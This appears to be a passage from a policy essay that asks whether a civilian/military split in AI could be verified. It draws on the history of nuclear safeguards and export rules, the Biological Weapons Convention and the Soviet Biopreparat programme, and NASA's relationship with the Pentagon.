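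Deployments would give the clearest evidence. If inspectors found a copy of the summariser on a classified network, connected to a database of intercepted messages, they would have little doubt about its purpose. But they would have to know where to look, and the kind of accounting used for nuclear material wouldn't help them. If 8 kg of plutonium is diverted to a weapons laboratory, 8 kg is missing from somewhere else, but hospitals still have their model weights after an intelligence unit copies them. An undeclared copy therefore leaves no shortfall to investigate. Iraq hid a weapons programme on the same site as buildings that inspectors visited twice a year, and a copy of a model takes up much less space.

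Inspectors would also struggle to decide when to visit. The IAEA sets its timetable by how long a country would need to turn material into weapon parts, and the shortest estimate is a week. The summariser could be switched to military use without any such delay, so an inspector who found only patient records in the morning could not rule out military use that afternoon. Monitoring would have to be continuous, and most of the time inspectors would rely on instruments in a building they don't control.

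According to Ehinger and Johnson, most monitoring systems at the Rokkasho reprocessing plant originally had little protection against tampering, and adding it later was expensive. They recommend that the operator, the state and the IAEA each have their own instruments wherever possible. They also report that the first attempts to add safeguards to the older Tokai reprocessing plant after construction were unusable or too weak. The IAEA began planning for Rokkasho in 1987, long before the plant was ready for testing. No treaty yet obliges the companies now building large data centres to leave room for an inspector's equipment.

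Under a more modest treaty, governments might declare the data centres that serve their armed forces, agree on a maximum number of chips in each, and let inspectors count and seal them. Inspectors could verify that cap much as they verify fuel assemblies, and they could treat a large undeclared data centre as a violation whatever its stated purpose. Such a treaty would limit how much computing an army keeps on its own premises, but it would do little about the intelligence unit in the example, which can rent time on the hospitals' machines.

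## Did sharing civilian nuclear technology spread weapons?

Much of what the nuclear powers shared after Eisenhower's 1953 speech was knowledge, which inspectors can't count the way they count uranium. American officials declassified reactor research for a United Nations conference in Geneva in 1955. Over the next two decades the United States, Canada, the Soviet Union and others trained foreign engineers and built reactors abroad. The United States also sent Iran about 6 kg of highly enriched uranium to fuel a research reactor in Tehran. The suppliers expected the conditions they attached to keep this assistance civilian, but India became the first country to show how such conditions could fail.

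### CIRUS and the 1974 test

In 1956 Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, later called CIRUS, and the United States provided the heavy water it needed. India promised to use both only for peaceful purposes. The IAEA did not open until the following year, and neither supplier insisted on inspections of its own.

Heavy water allowed CIRUS to run on natural uranium, so India did not have to learn how to enrich it. A working reactor turns a little of its uranium fuel into plutonium. India needed a chemical plant to separate this plutonium from the used fuel, a step called reprocessing. Fuhrmann's dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy* (2008), describes how India built one between 1958 and 1964 with equipment from the United States and Europe and with American training. Suppliers raised few objections because most people still assumed that countries would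 reprocess fuel only for civilian reasons.

In May 1974 India exploded a device made with plutonium from CIRUS and called it a "peaceful nuclear explosive". The phrase sounded less strange then, because American and Soviet engineers had both experimented with nuclear explosions for digging and mining. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which India had refused to sign, even promised its members the benefits of peaceful explosions. But the same device could also be used as a weapon. Canada cut off its nuclear help, but the suppliers had no agreed way to overrule India's claim that the explosion was consistent with its promise of peaceful use.

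It is harder to say whether the aid prompted India's interest in nuclear explosives. The dissertation quotes Roberta Wohlstetter, who wrote in 1978 that the Canadian and American aid arrived before India had "revealed a strong interest in nuclear explosives". This timing fits the view that having the technology tempts governments to build weapons, but a government can be interested for years before revealing it.

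Carl Robichaud, who funds work on nuclear risk, describes in the magazine Asterisk how the suppliers responded by tightening their rules. Exporters drew up a "trigger list" of items they would sell only under IAEA safeguards and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1978 the United States made its nuclear exports conditional on safeguards at every nuclear facility in the buyer's country, including those built without American help. The suppliers' group adopted the same condition in 1992. Before these rules, a country outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty could buy a reactor, accept inspections there and keep its other plants closed to inspectors.

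Far fewer countries built nuclear weapons than governments had feared. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have a military nuclear capability by the 1970s, and after India's test the CIA listed ten more countries with the potential and incentives to follow. Only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea did, and South Africa later dismantled its weapons. Robichaud attributes the small number partly to export rules, but also to alliances, sanctions, military threats and a growing sense that ordinary countries don't have nuclear weapons. We therefore can't infer from the number of nuclear states what effect sharing reactors had on its own.

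### What the statistical studies found

*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) examines more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. Fuhrmann found that countries receiving peaceful help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to finish one, especially if they also faced security threats. The link held even for help that suppliers regarded as harmless, such as training scientists or providing a research reactor. He concluded that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist.

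His explanation is that civilian help gives a country skills and equipment that a weapons programme can use, and makes leaders more willing to begin one. His dissertation gives the example of South Africa, where American help with peaceful enrichment preceded a weapons programme that policymakers later attributed to a "technological can-do mentality". He admits that they also worried about international isolation and Cuban troops in neighbouring Angola.

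Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, studied a much narrower kind of help, which he calls sensitive assistance. It covers help designing or building a weapon, significant amounts of weapons-grade material, and help with plants that could make such material, but not ordinary reactors or scientific exchanges. He found twelve recipients, beginning with China in 1958, and followed 156 countries from 1945 to 2000 to see which acquired nuclear weapons.

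Kroenig's main estimate is that sensitive nuclear help raised a country's risk of acquiring the bomb in any given year about eightfold (an increase of 711%). The estimate accounts for wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances and type of government. Among the 18 countries that already had weapons programmes, the increase was 338%. Industrial capacity mattered more than foreign help, raising the risk about thirtyfold.

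The IAEA itself also helps its members through a technical cooperation programme. Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, found that countries receiving this help with the nuclear fuel cycle, the steps from mining uranium to handling used fuel, were more likely to pursue weapons. The IAEA's aid may therefore have made diversion, which the agency is responsible for checking, slightly easier.

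Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, found little sign that countries that build nuclear power stations are more likely to seek the bomb. Twenty-eight countries had a power reactor running or under construction between 1945 and 2009 and never pursued weapons. Of the seventeen countries that pursued them after 1954, only five had first begun work on a power reactor, and only Argentina had one already producing power. Scholars still disagree about whether Argentina wanted a bomb.

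Miller also compared countries with and without energy programmes, and the results shift with the definitions:

| Comparison | With an energy programme | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year, counting only operating power reactors | 0.17% | 0.25% |
| The same, counting reactors under construction too | 0.51% | 0.20% |
| Weapons programmes that produced a bomb | 4 of 9 | 3 of 8 |
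| The same, if North Korea counts as having an energy programme | 5 of 10 | 2 of 7 |

Once he allowed for wealth and industrial capacity, the difference in the second row shrank to 40% higher odds and was far from statistically significant. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven. In seven of his nine main models, energy programmes were associated with a lower likelihood of weapons, but none of the effects was distinguishable from zero.

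### Why the results differ

These authors disagree less than their titles suggest, because they counted different things. Miller left out research reactors because many countries, from Denmark to Ghana, have them without ever building a power station, and he wanted to inform a debate about power stations in the Middle East. He could be entirely right about power stations, but his measure leaves out CIRUS, a research reactor and the most famous case of civilian help leading to a bomb.

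Fuhrmann's measure has the opposite problem, because it counts agreements even when no reactor followed. Miller points out that more than twenty countries signed deals related to nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. If such agreements still go together with weapons programmes, the reactors can't be the reason. Training and contacts may have mattered more, or governments that were already curious about weapons may have signed more agreements.

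Kroenig's result is the strongest of the four, but much of it concerns help that was never meant to be civilian. Three recipients acquired weapons during the period he studied. The Soviet Union gave China parts for enrichment and reprocessing plants, partly to strengthen it against the United States. France gave Israel a weapon design and let Israeli observers watch French nuclear tests, and China gave Pakistan a weapon design. No rule separating civilian from military use applied in those cases, so they can't show that such a rule failed. Plants sold under a civilian label are better evidence on that question, and Brazil, which bought German technology this way, has no nuclear weapons.

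Selection is also a problem, because a government that wants the bomb has a strong reason to seek reactors and training. The wish for weapons may therefore explain the help. Kroenig tried to deal with this by matching each recipient with a similar country that had received nothing, and the estimated effect rose to more than 1,200%. But he could match only on things he could measure, such as income and rivalries, not on secret ambitions. His comparison among countries that already had weapons programmes is more persuasive on this point, since all of them wanted the bomb to some degree. The effect there was less than half as large, though still considerable.

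All of these studies also rely on very few cases. Nine countries acquired weapons in Kroenig's period. In Miller's data, the 0.51% in the second row represents about four weapons programmes, and the 0.17% above it represents one, so one disputed country can change the result. Iran began building a power station at Bushehr in 1975, stopped work during its war with Iraq, and started its weapons programme while the site was idle. When Miller dropped Iran from his simplest model, the evidence that energy programmes encourage weapons went from borderline to weak. North Korea has as much influence on the last two rows of the table. It said that its reactors were for energy, but satellite images showed no power lines connected to them.

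*Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the same difficulty in studies of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Governments hide their weapons programmes, so researchers have to guess when some of them began and ended. A country may also have joined the treaty because it never wanted the bomb, in which case researchers may credit the treaty with a decision the country had already made.

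The statistics are weak, but some kinds of civilian help appear to have been riskier than others. Case histories and statistics both point fairly consistently to enrichment and reprocessing plants as the main danger. Physics suggests the same, since making the fissile material is the hardest step in building a bomb. The evidence of risk from training and research reactors is suggestive but not conclusive. There isn't much evidence of harm from power stations that run on imported fuel.

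Hymans (2011) goes further and argues that civilian cooperation may often have slowed developing countries' progress toward being able to build weapons. That would reverse Fuhrmann's conclusion for many of the countries that worry people most. His argument is hard to test against the same small set of cases.

### Help that creates dependence

Miller thinks one disadvantage of nuclear power stations for a government that secretly wants a bomb is that they attract attention. He compared 60 declassified American intelligence assessments and found that analysts underestimated a weapons programme 14.8% of the time when the country had an energy programme, and 51.5% of the time when it didn't. They were also far more likely to overestimate the weapons programmes of countries with power stations, so they were more suspicious of these countries without being much more accurate about them. The sample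 covers only documents the government chose to release, which may make the analysts look more accurate than they were.

The other disadvantage is that a supplier can cut off the fuel. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had nuclear power, but only twelve made fuel rods for the most common type of power reactor. In the 1970s Taiwan had a weapons programme and was also building nuclear power stations to reduce its dependence on imported oil. At a 1977 meeting on American pressure, most officials said Taiwan had to accept Washington's demands, because nuclear plants would soon provide half its electricity and the Americans controlled the fuel. The United States and Canada made a similar threat to South Korea. Taiwan and South Korea both gave up their weapons programmes in the late 1970s, though they also feared losing American military protection.

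Sweden is a useful comparison with India. Swedish planners designed their energy programme in the late 1940s partly to prepare for a bomb, with plutonium as a by-product. By the early 1960s their reactors depended on American heavy water, and using them for weapons would have broken the spirit of the agreement with Washington. Cheap American enriched uranium, which came with inspections, then made a different type of reactor more attractive. Both Sweden and India had received American heavy water under a peaceful-use promise, but only Sweden, which wanted decades of further supplies, treated the promise as a constraint.

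Miller acknowledges that his examples are easy cases, since Sweden, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were all friendly with the United States. Leverage also depends on the supplier's willingness to use it. The United States sanctioned India and Pakistan in the late 1970s, then waived the sanctions when other interests seemed more important. South African leaders expected sanctions to continue because of apartheid, whatever they did about nuclear weapons. A country that needs no foreign fuel for its weapons work can also escape this pressure by not building nuclear power stations, as Israel did.

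Recent American policy relies on this leverage but is more willing to allow enrichment and reprocessing, the dangerous part of the technology. The United States signed a civilian nuclear agreement with Thailand in January 2025 and announced in November that it had finished negotiating one with Saudi Arabia. The Saudi crown prince had said in 2018 that his country would build a bomb if Iran did. Fuhrmann worries about this combination of peaceful help and a security threat. The United Arab Emirates had promised in its 2009 agreement not to enrich or reprocess. Also in November 2025, Washington said it would support a process leading to South Korean enrichment and reprocessing for peaceful purposes, though in the 1970s it had worked hard to stop South Korea from getting a reprocessing plant.

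Writers on AI draw cautious lessons from this record. Hatz and her co-author write that the unintended results of Atoms for Peace included faster proliferation "in some cases" as well as the institutions it helped to create. Robichaud is more encouraged by the way the rules were later tightened. Like Belfield, he thinks that weak early rules can grow stronger, especially after a shock such as India's nuclear test, and that computing power is probably what AI rules should control. But he doubts that separating military from peaceful uses is the main challenge in AI, because safety experts worry just as much about powerful civilian systems escaping control.

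### India's two lists

In 2005 the United States offered to resume civilian nuclear trade with India, which had openly tested weapons and had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India could not put every facility under safeguards without giving up its arsenal, so in 2006 it published a plan to separate its civilian facilities from its military ones and open only the civilian ones to inspectors. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its 1992 rule, and American and other foreign companies could then sell to the civilian facilities.

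India had 22 ordinary power reactors running or under construction, and it put 14 of them on the civilian list. Six of these were already under safeguards or due to be, because foreign suppliers had required it, so the plan brought eight more under safeguards. The remaining eight power reactors stayed outside, along with the fast breeder reactors, which can produce more plutonium than they consume, and the research reactors that make plutonium for weapons. India shut down one of those research reactors, CIRUS, in 2010 as agreed, but never opened it to inspectors.

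The eight excluded power reactors also supply the national grid, and Indian planners did not exclude them for being weapons plants. The plan's criteria allowed a facility to stay off the civilian list because it stood in a larger complex of strategic significance, even if it normally did no strategic work. The plan therefore separates facilities by whether inspectors may enter them, which is much easier to check than what they are used for. A foreign supplier can be fairly confident that fuel sold to a listed reactor stays there.

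A supplier can be fairly confident that safeguards would detect diversion of the uranium it sells, but much less confident that the sale has no effect on weapons. India was short of uranium in the mid-2000s. Suppose it needed 500 tonnes a year for its power stations and could mine only 450. Any uranium it sent to a weapons reactor would then reduce the electricity it could generate. If it bought 300 tonnes a year abroad for its safeguarded reactors, its mines would have 250 tonnes to spare, and some of that could go to the military without reducing electricity generation. Inspectors would find no diversion, because all the imported uranium would still be where they expected it.

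The plan did bring eight more power reactors under inspection, and India has kept those reactors open to the IAEA. But India already had nuclear weapons, and nothing in the arrangement limited how many more it could make.

### Tritium from a power station

The United States legally separates its commercial power stations from its weapons program, but it has worked around that separation while complying with the letter of the law. In the early 1980s, Reagan administration officials raised the idea of making warheads with plutonium from the used fuel of commercial power stations. Congress responded in 1982 by amending the Atomic Energy Act to forbid the use of "special nuclear material" (a term that covers plutonium and enriched uranium) from licensed commercial reactors in nuclear explosives.

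American warheads also need tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that increases the power of the explosion. About 5.5% of it decays every year, so the government has to keep replacing it. The last military reactor that made it closed in 1988. A decade later, the energy department decided to produce tritium at power stations belonging to the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned electricity company. Since 2003 the company has placed rods containing lithium in its Watts Bar reactor in Tennessee. Neutrons from the reactor turn some of the lithium into tritium, and the government extracts the gas at a site in South Carolina.

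US law allows a civilian power reactor to produce tritium for nuclear weapons because tritium is not special nuclear material. The Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't forbid it either, since the treaty recognises the United States as one of five nuclear-weapon states. One reactor can therefore supply electricity to homes and tritium to the arsenal at the same time. The 1982 rule named the materials that worried lawmakers, but it did not cover tritium, which the weapons programme later needed.

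Promises to foreign suppliers have proved more restrictive than the American statute. Much of the enriched uranium on the market comes with an obligation to use it only peacefully, and the government holds that such fuel cannot go into Watts Bar while the reactor is making tritium. The last American enrichment plant free of these obligations closed in 2013, and the energy department has since had to stretch its remaining stocks of unrestricted uranium. Both kinds of fuel produce the same electricity, but the government tracks them separately because its suppliers made peaceful use a condition of sale.

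## Did promises about purpose hold in biology?

Nuclear suppliers can attach a peaceful-use condition to a particular shipment of uranium and track the shipment. The Biological Weapons Convention's condition applies to what a government intends to do, and the treaty has no inspectors. Its record since 1975 shows how well governments keep such a promise without inspections.

Article I applies the general purpose criterion to developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring and keeping germs and toxins. A second clause forbids weapons and equipment designed to use them in war. A vaccine laboratory can justify keeping a few test tubes of anthrax, but not several tonnes. Between those extremes, whether a stock is allowed depends on what the laboratory plans to do next. The article doesn't list research among the forbidden activities, so a government can study a dangerous germ for years before anyone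 can accuse it of developing a weapon.

A member of the Biological Weapons Convention that suspects another of violating it can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto, as the Soviet Union did. Russia lodged the first such complaint in 2022, about American-funded laboratories in Ukraine. Only Russia and China voted for an investigation.

Governments accepted a treaty without inspectors partly because they expected to give up little. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*, a history of the treaty, American negotiators argued in 1969 that chemical weapons were the harder problem because armies had used them in modern war and many states kept stocks to deter an attack. Those states would want reliable assurance that others had disarmed before disarming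 themselves. When the General Assembly endorsed the biological treaty in 1971 by 110 votes to none, France abstained, partly because it thought the international controls inadequate.

### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union opposed a separate treaty on biological weapons until March 1971. That year, its leaders issued a top-secret edict to develop modern biotechnology for military use. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, reconstructs that decision mainly from the accounts of former weapons scientists, because the official records are still secret.

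The Soviet armed forces had worked on germ weapons since the late 1920s, but by the 1960s the programme was fairly small, and some officers thought it pointless beside nuclear weapons. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, rescued it. He argued that the Pentagon would probably use genetic engineering to create new germs. Soviet biology was far behind the West's, because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko and suppressed genetics. In a remark that may be apocryphal, Ovchinnikov said that nobody in the Party leadership would pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Several scientists who knew the programme said that he had little interest in weapons and wanted influence and money to distribute.

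The edict also ordered the creation of Biopreparat, which outsiders knew as a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. It began work in 1973 or 1974, after the Soviet Union signed the treaty but before it took effect. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts nearly 50 institutes and factories that worked on weapons under the cover of Biopreparat, the Academy of Sciences and the health and agriculture ministries, in addition to five openly military sites. Estimates of Biopreparat's staff range from about 30,000 to more than 50,000. The higher figure comes from Wasil and colleagues, who also report that the programme stockpiled anthrax and smallpox and prepared some agents for delivery by intercontinental missile.

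The cover was convincing because it was partly true. In 1974 the government issued a second edict, on using biotechnology in medicine, agriculture and industry. Some of Biopreparat's plants could serve both civilian and military purposes, so a visitor might have seen ordinary civilian production. Officials gave the weapons work a higher secrecy classification than the nuclear programme, which Zilinskas attributes to the weapons work being illegal. Even Biopreparat's managers did not learn how the leadership made its decisions. The KGB told Biopreparat's scientists that the United States was secretly doing the same work, although some of them found the briefings crude.

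### How the truth came out

In April and May 1979, anthrax killed at least 68 people in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, while American agencies suspected that spores had escaped from a military microbiology facility there. Nobody could send inspectors, so outsiders argued over second-hand reports. Declassified files at the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, show that the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson at first doubted the American explanation. An American professor who was living in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak reported nothing unusual to him.

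Meselson got to the city only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. His team interviewed victims' relatives and local doctors, and collected documents that officials had failed to confiscate. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) reports that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the military facility to the edge of the city. Livestock had died farther along the same line. The strip matched the wind direction shortly before the outbreak, a pattern that an escaped cloud of spores would explain but bad meat would not. The evidence is very strong, but it took fifteen years to assemble and concerned a single military site.

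Insiders exposed Biopreparat. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist there, defected to Britain in 1989 and described a programme ten times larger than Western governments had suspected. Kanatjan Alibekov, its second-ranking scientist, confirmed this after he moved to the United States in 1992. That year President Yeltsin ordered the weapons work to stop and admitted that it had broken the treaty. Under President Putin, Russian officials again call the old programme defensive, and Zilinskas notes that the military institutes remain closed to outsiders.

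### Renunciations that held

President Nixon ended the American weapons programme in November 1969, before any treaty required it, and extended the ban to toxins three months later. Between 1970 and 1972 the armed forces destroyed their agents and munitions while American and foreign reporters watched, and the government began converting the weapons laboratories at Fort Detrick, in Maryland, to cancer research. Canada, Sweden and Britain declared that they had no biological weapons and would not make any, and France banned them by law in 1972. No defector from these countries has described anything like Biopreparat.

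The Soviet government doesn't seem to have believed the Americans. Zilinskas writes that the Soviet health minister and three other officials toured the former weapons laboratories in August 1972 and complained that the tour was superficial. The conversion had hardly begun, so they saw the buildings much as the Army had left them. The United States had also damaged its own credibility. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes an American deception campaign in the late 1960s that falsely implied the country had a secret germ weapons programme. Although the United States was keeping its promise, it had no good way to correct that impression without inspectors.

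The suspicion would have been hard to remove even with better tours, because defensive research closely resembles the early stages of weapons research. Soviet weapons scientists in the 1920s put animals in closed chambers and released germs into the air to see how quickly the animals died. Scientists testing whether a vaccine protects soldiers against airborne anthrax have to do much the same thing. The two programmes diverge later, when the weapons programme grows the germ in bulk and loads it into bombs, and a government can stay just short of that point for as long as it likes.

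Each side could therefore assume the worst about the other's work. Zilinskas cites two retired Soviet generals who wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1977 that the United States had long been developing "genetic weapons". Their evidence came from Pentagon budget documents, including a plan that they said had produced a plague strain resistant to antibiotics. Zilinskas thinks the American weapons programme they inferred was fictitious. But in the late 1990s the CIA came close to what the treaty forbids when it had a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet built and tested with harmless material, to learn how well such a weapon would spread its contents. American officials regarded this as defence, an explanation that few people in Washington would have accepted from Russia. Article I forbids weapons designed for hostile use but doesn't explain how to treat a working model of one.

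### The protocol of 2001

After Yeltsin's admission, the treaty's members tried to add inspections. The U.S. Department of State records that experts studied possible measures in 1992 and 1993, and that a special conference in 1994 set up a group to draft a legally binding agreement. By 2001 the draft required governments to declare certain laboratories and factories, and called for an international body to visit them and investigate suspicions.

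The United States rejected the draft that year. According to Wasil and colleagues, the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, objected that a cheating state could still hide a large effort at sites it did not have to declare. Washington also feared that visitors would learn companies' secrets. By this reasoning, inspections would be too weak to catch cheating and still too intrusive for industry, the combination that Vaynman and Volpe expect to block agreements in their dead zone.

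Biopreparat lends some weight to Mahley's objection, because its weapons scientists worked inside an industry with many legitimate reasons to own fermenters. But visits would have made the deception much harder, because Pasechnik's and Alibekov's colleagues would have had to give foreign microbiologists consistent cover stories. Instead of visits, members have annual forms on which they report their own laboratories, defence programmes and vaccine plants. They agreed to exchange these forms in the late 1980s, while Biopreparat was still running, and a support unit of three people has handled them since 2006.

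The talks stopped because the group worked by consensus, so one objection was enough to end them. Some delegations wanted to continue without the Americans, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025).

### The talks in 2026

Members returned to the subject only in 2022, when they created a working group to strengthen the treaty and gave it seven topics, one of them compliance and verification. The group also works by consensus. It failed to finish in December 2025, when about half of its draft report had been agreed. By the end of its August 2026 session, delegates had accepted 93.5% of the text in formal or informal meetings, according to Richard Guthrie's *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (CBW Events, 2026). Guthrie has followed the treaty's meetings for two decades. But the agreed text is provisional until members accept the whole report.

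The draft would set up one body to follow developments in science and another to organise help with peaceful biology. Even if adopted in full, it would not bring inspectors. Negotiators were still settling what future discussions of verification should cover. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that the United States raised questions about the phrase "legally-binding" in that part of the text, and that Iran and Russia had objected to the direction of the talks in recent sessions.

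Members also disagree over the treaty's own version of the Atoms for Peace bargain. Article X gives them a right to take part in the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful biology. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), some states want easier access, while others insist on their right to refuse exports that could help someone make a weapon. Biology has no safeguards to attach to these exports, so an exporter that distrusts a buyer can only refuse.

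Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement the process "risks imploding". The final session opened in Geneva on 7 December. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told delegates the treaty still had no way to verify compliance.

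### Rules that scientists made

Biologists were meanwhile writing their own rules. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, and replaced the pause with safety guidelines that required stricter containment for riskier experiments. They were concerned with accidents, and the organisers left deliberate misuse, including weapons, off the agenda. By then the Soviet government had already set up Biopreparat to apply the same techniques to germ weapons.

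Scientists took up misuse in earnest after the anthrax letters of 2001. The National Research Council's 2004 report, often called the Fink report after its chairman, the geneticist Gerald Fink, proposed that reviewers look closely at seven kinds of experiment before they began. These were experiments that would:

- make a vaccine ineffective
- make a germ resistant to useful drugs
- make a germ deadlier, or a harmless one dangerous
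- help a germ spread more easily
- let it infect new species
- help it escape detection
- help someone turn it into a weapon

Most items on the list describe what an experiment would produce, so reviewers can check them without judging the researcher's intent, much as inspectors can with the chemical treaty's schedules. A government advisory board adopted a similar list of seven items in 2007, and Grinbaum and Adomaitis propose adapting it to research on large language models.

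Reviewers still have to consider purpose, because once they flag an experiment they must decide whether its benefits justify it. Grinbaum and Adomaitis point to the team that reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus in 2005. The team had written of "historical curiosity" in its paper, and late in the revisions it added a statement that the work's fundamental purpose was to protect public health. The statement may well have been sincere, but it shows how easily a researcher can supply a purpose when asked for one.

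The hardest test came when two teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between mammals. They too said the work would protect public health. Critics thought the risk of a man-made pandemic outweighed that benefit. The argument began after the virus had been made, and restrictions on publishing the work lasted only a few months. The US government later froze funding for such experiments, then lifted the freeze in 2017 when it adopted a formal review procedure.

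In May 2024 the Biden administration combined the rules for dual-use research and for potential pandemic germs into one policy, due to take effect a year later. The day before it was due, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. His order also restricted federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which gives a germ new or stronger abilities. It cut off this funding in countries such as China and suspended it at home until a new policy was ready. Institutions that broke the rules could lose federal grants for up to five years. By August 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats*, the administration was reviving biosecurity work it had cut, out of fear that AI could help someone carry out an attack.

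These rules work best on people who want to comply. A university that depends on federal grants has good reason to submit its experiments for review, and the review may catch a danger the scientists missed. But the rules mostly apply through funding, so they would not have reached a secret state programme. They also address harm, so an intelligence unit's wish to use a summariser would not give a reviewer working from the Fink list grounds to object.

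### How much the taboo explains

Many people in the 1970s feared that germ weapons would spread widely, but that didn't happen. Guthrie, writing for CBW Events, gives the Biological Weapons Convention much of the credit and thinks the treaty's critics overlook this success. The UN disarmament office's page *Biological Weapons Convention* lists 189 members and describes a strong norm against the weapons. On this view, most governments were restrained mainly by their disgust at germ warfare and their fear of being caught preparing for it, rather than by inspectors.

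The behaviour of the Soviet Union, the one major violator, partly supports this. As early as 1938, when a Soviet marshal said publicly that his country was ready to use germ weapons if an enemy did, the Kremlin's civilian leaders thought it a serious indiscretion. The later programme needed extreme secrecy, and Russian officials who deny it today implicitly concede that it would have been wrong. A government that has to hide a weapon from most of its own generals will also find it harder to train with the weapon and plan for its use.

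But many states may have kept the promise because they had no use for the weapon. Germs act slowly, and wind can carry them back over the army that released them. American officials had concluded by 1969 that biological weapons had little military value, and the United States had nuclear weapons to rely on. If other states also had little use for biological weapons, their compliance is weak evidence that the promise restrained them. Nor can anyone be sure how many states complied, since the largest violation went unproved for well over a decade. The Soviet Union is the clearest case of a government that came to want the weapon after promising not to have it, and it broke the promise.

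The taboo deserves more credit than that, because a norm can also keep governments from wanting a weapon in the first place.

Officers and scientists who regard germ warfare as disgraceful are less likely to propose it, and historians cannot count proposals that were never made.

Military AI has much less of this support. Some uses, such as drones that hunt people without human control, provoke something like the revulsion that germ weapons do, which might help sustain a promise not to build them. Summarising intercepted messages provokes no such revulsion, and armies plainly want to do it. A broken promise would also be less likely to be exposed. Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people, two of whom eventually told foreign governments what they knew, whereas a dozen analysts could run a forbidden summariser on a few servers.

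## Do civilian institutions stay civilian? Space agencies and research bodies

Biopreparat was a weapons programme with a civilian name, but a government can also set up an institution that really is civilian, with a charter that leaves military work to other bodies. The institution still depends on that government for money, so the charter matters most when the government starts to want military help. Space agencies are a good test, because a rocket that carries a telescope can also carry a warhead, and governments on three continents have turned to their space agencies for help with defence.

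### NASA and the Pentagon

President Eisenhower signed the act that created NASA in July 1958. The original text, in NASA's *National Aeronautics and Space Act of 1958 (Unamended)* (1958), gives space activities to a civilian agency but reserves for the Department of Defense anything "peculiar to or primarily associated with the development of weapons systems", military operations or national defence. If the two disagree about who should run a project, the president decides. NASA's head must come from civilian life, and the agency must spread its results as widely as is practicable. Although the act puts civilian and military projects under separate control, it also aims to pass discoveries of military value to the defence agencies and allows the armed forces to lend staff to NASA.

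NASA and the security agencies needed each other from the start. NASA's first astronauts to reach orbit went up on Atlas rockets, which the Air Force had developed as nuclear missiles. Much of the other cooperation stayed secret for decades. *NASA's Secret Relationships* (David 2015) reconstructs it from declassified documents. The CIA passed off its U-2 spy plane as a weather aircraft, and NASA took over the cover story from its predecessor agency. When the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 in May 1960, the lie embarrassed NASA badly, but its officials kept privately advising the CIA on cover stories for other aircraft. From 1963 until the 1980s, engineers at a NASA research centre also built models of Soviet aircraft, missiles and spacecraft from secret photographs and tested them in wind tunnels.

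Spy technology also helped NASA. To choose landing sites for Apollo, the agency took sharp photographs of the Moon in 1966 and 1967 with a camera designed for a cancelled reconnaissance satellite. But the intelligence agencies restricted NASA's photography of the Earth. A 1965 agreement limited its cameras to a resolution of about 20 metres from low orbit, and intelligence officials reviewed astronauts' photographs before publication until 1975.

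NASA and the Pentagon cooperated most closely on the Space Shuttle. NASA had little political support for a space station or a Mars mission, so it won the Pentagon's backing by accepting a larger vehicle and cargo bay than it needed. David calls this the only time that military requirements determined the size of a NASA spacecraft. NASA paid most of the cost. The Pentagon planned to use about 20 flights a year, but the Shuttle flew only ten secret military missions in total, the last in 1992. It never managed the heaviest loads in the original specification, and the disappointed armed forces went back to launching their satellites on ordinary rockets. The 1958 act played no part in that decision.

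NASA did not run its own spy satellites. The Pentagon and the CIA put theirs under a separate body, the National Reconnaissance Office, which the National Security Archive dates to September 1961. In the early 1960s NASA planned a joint satellite with the Pentagon to measure the shape of the Earth. Scientists wanted these measurements, and the military could use them to aim missiles. NASA refused to take part until the Pentagon agreed to leave most of the data unclassified.

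The same argument returned in 1975, when the Pentagon feared that readings from an ocean satellite could make Soviet submarine missiles more accurate. NASA rejected a request to encrypt them but agreed to restrict data from the waters where Soviet submarines operated. Two years later President Carter ordered the release of all the data. Openness let foreign scientists use civilian data, but it didn't keep military and intelligence users away from it. The US Navy wanted the ocean readings for its own missiles, and the CIA routinely used pictures from NASA's Landsat satellites to estimate the Soviet wheat harvest.

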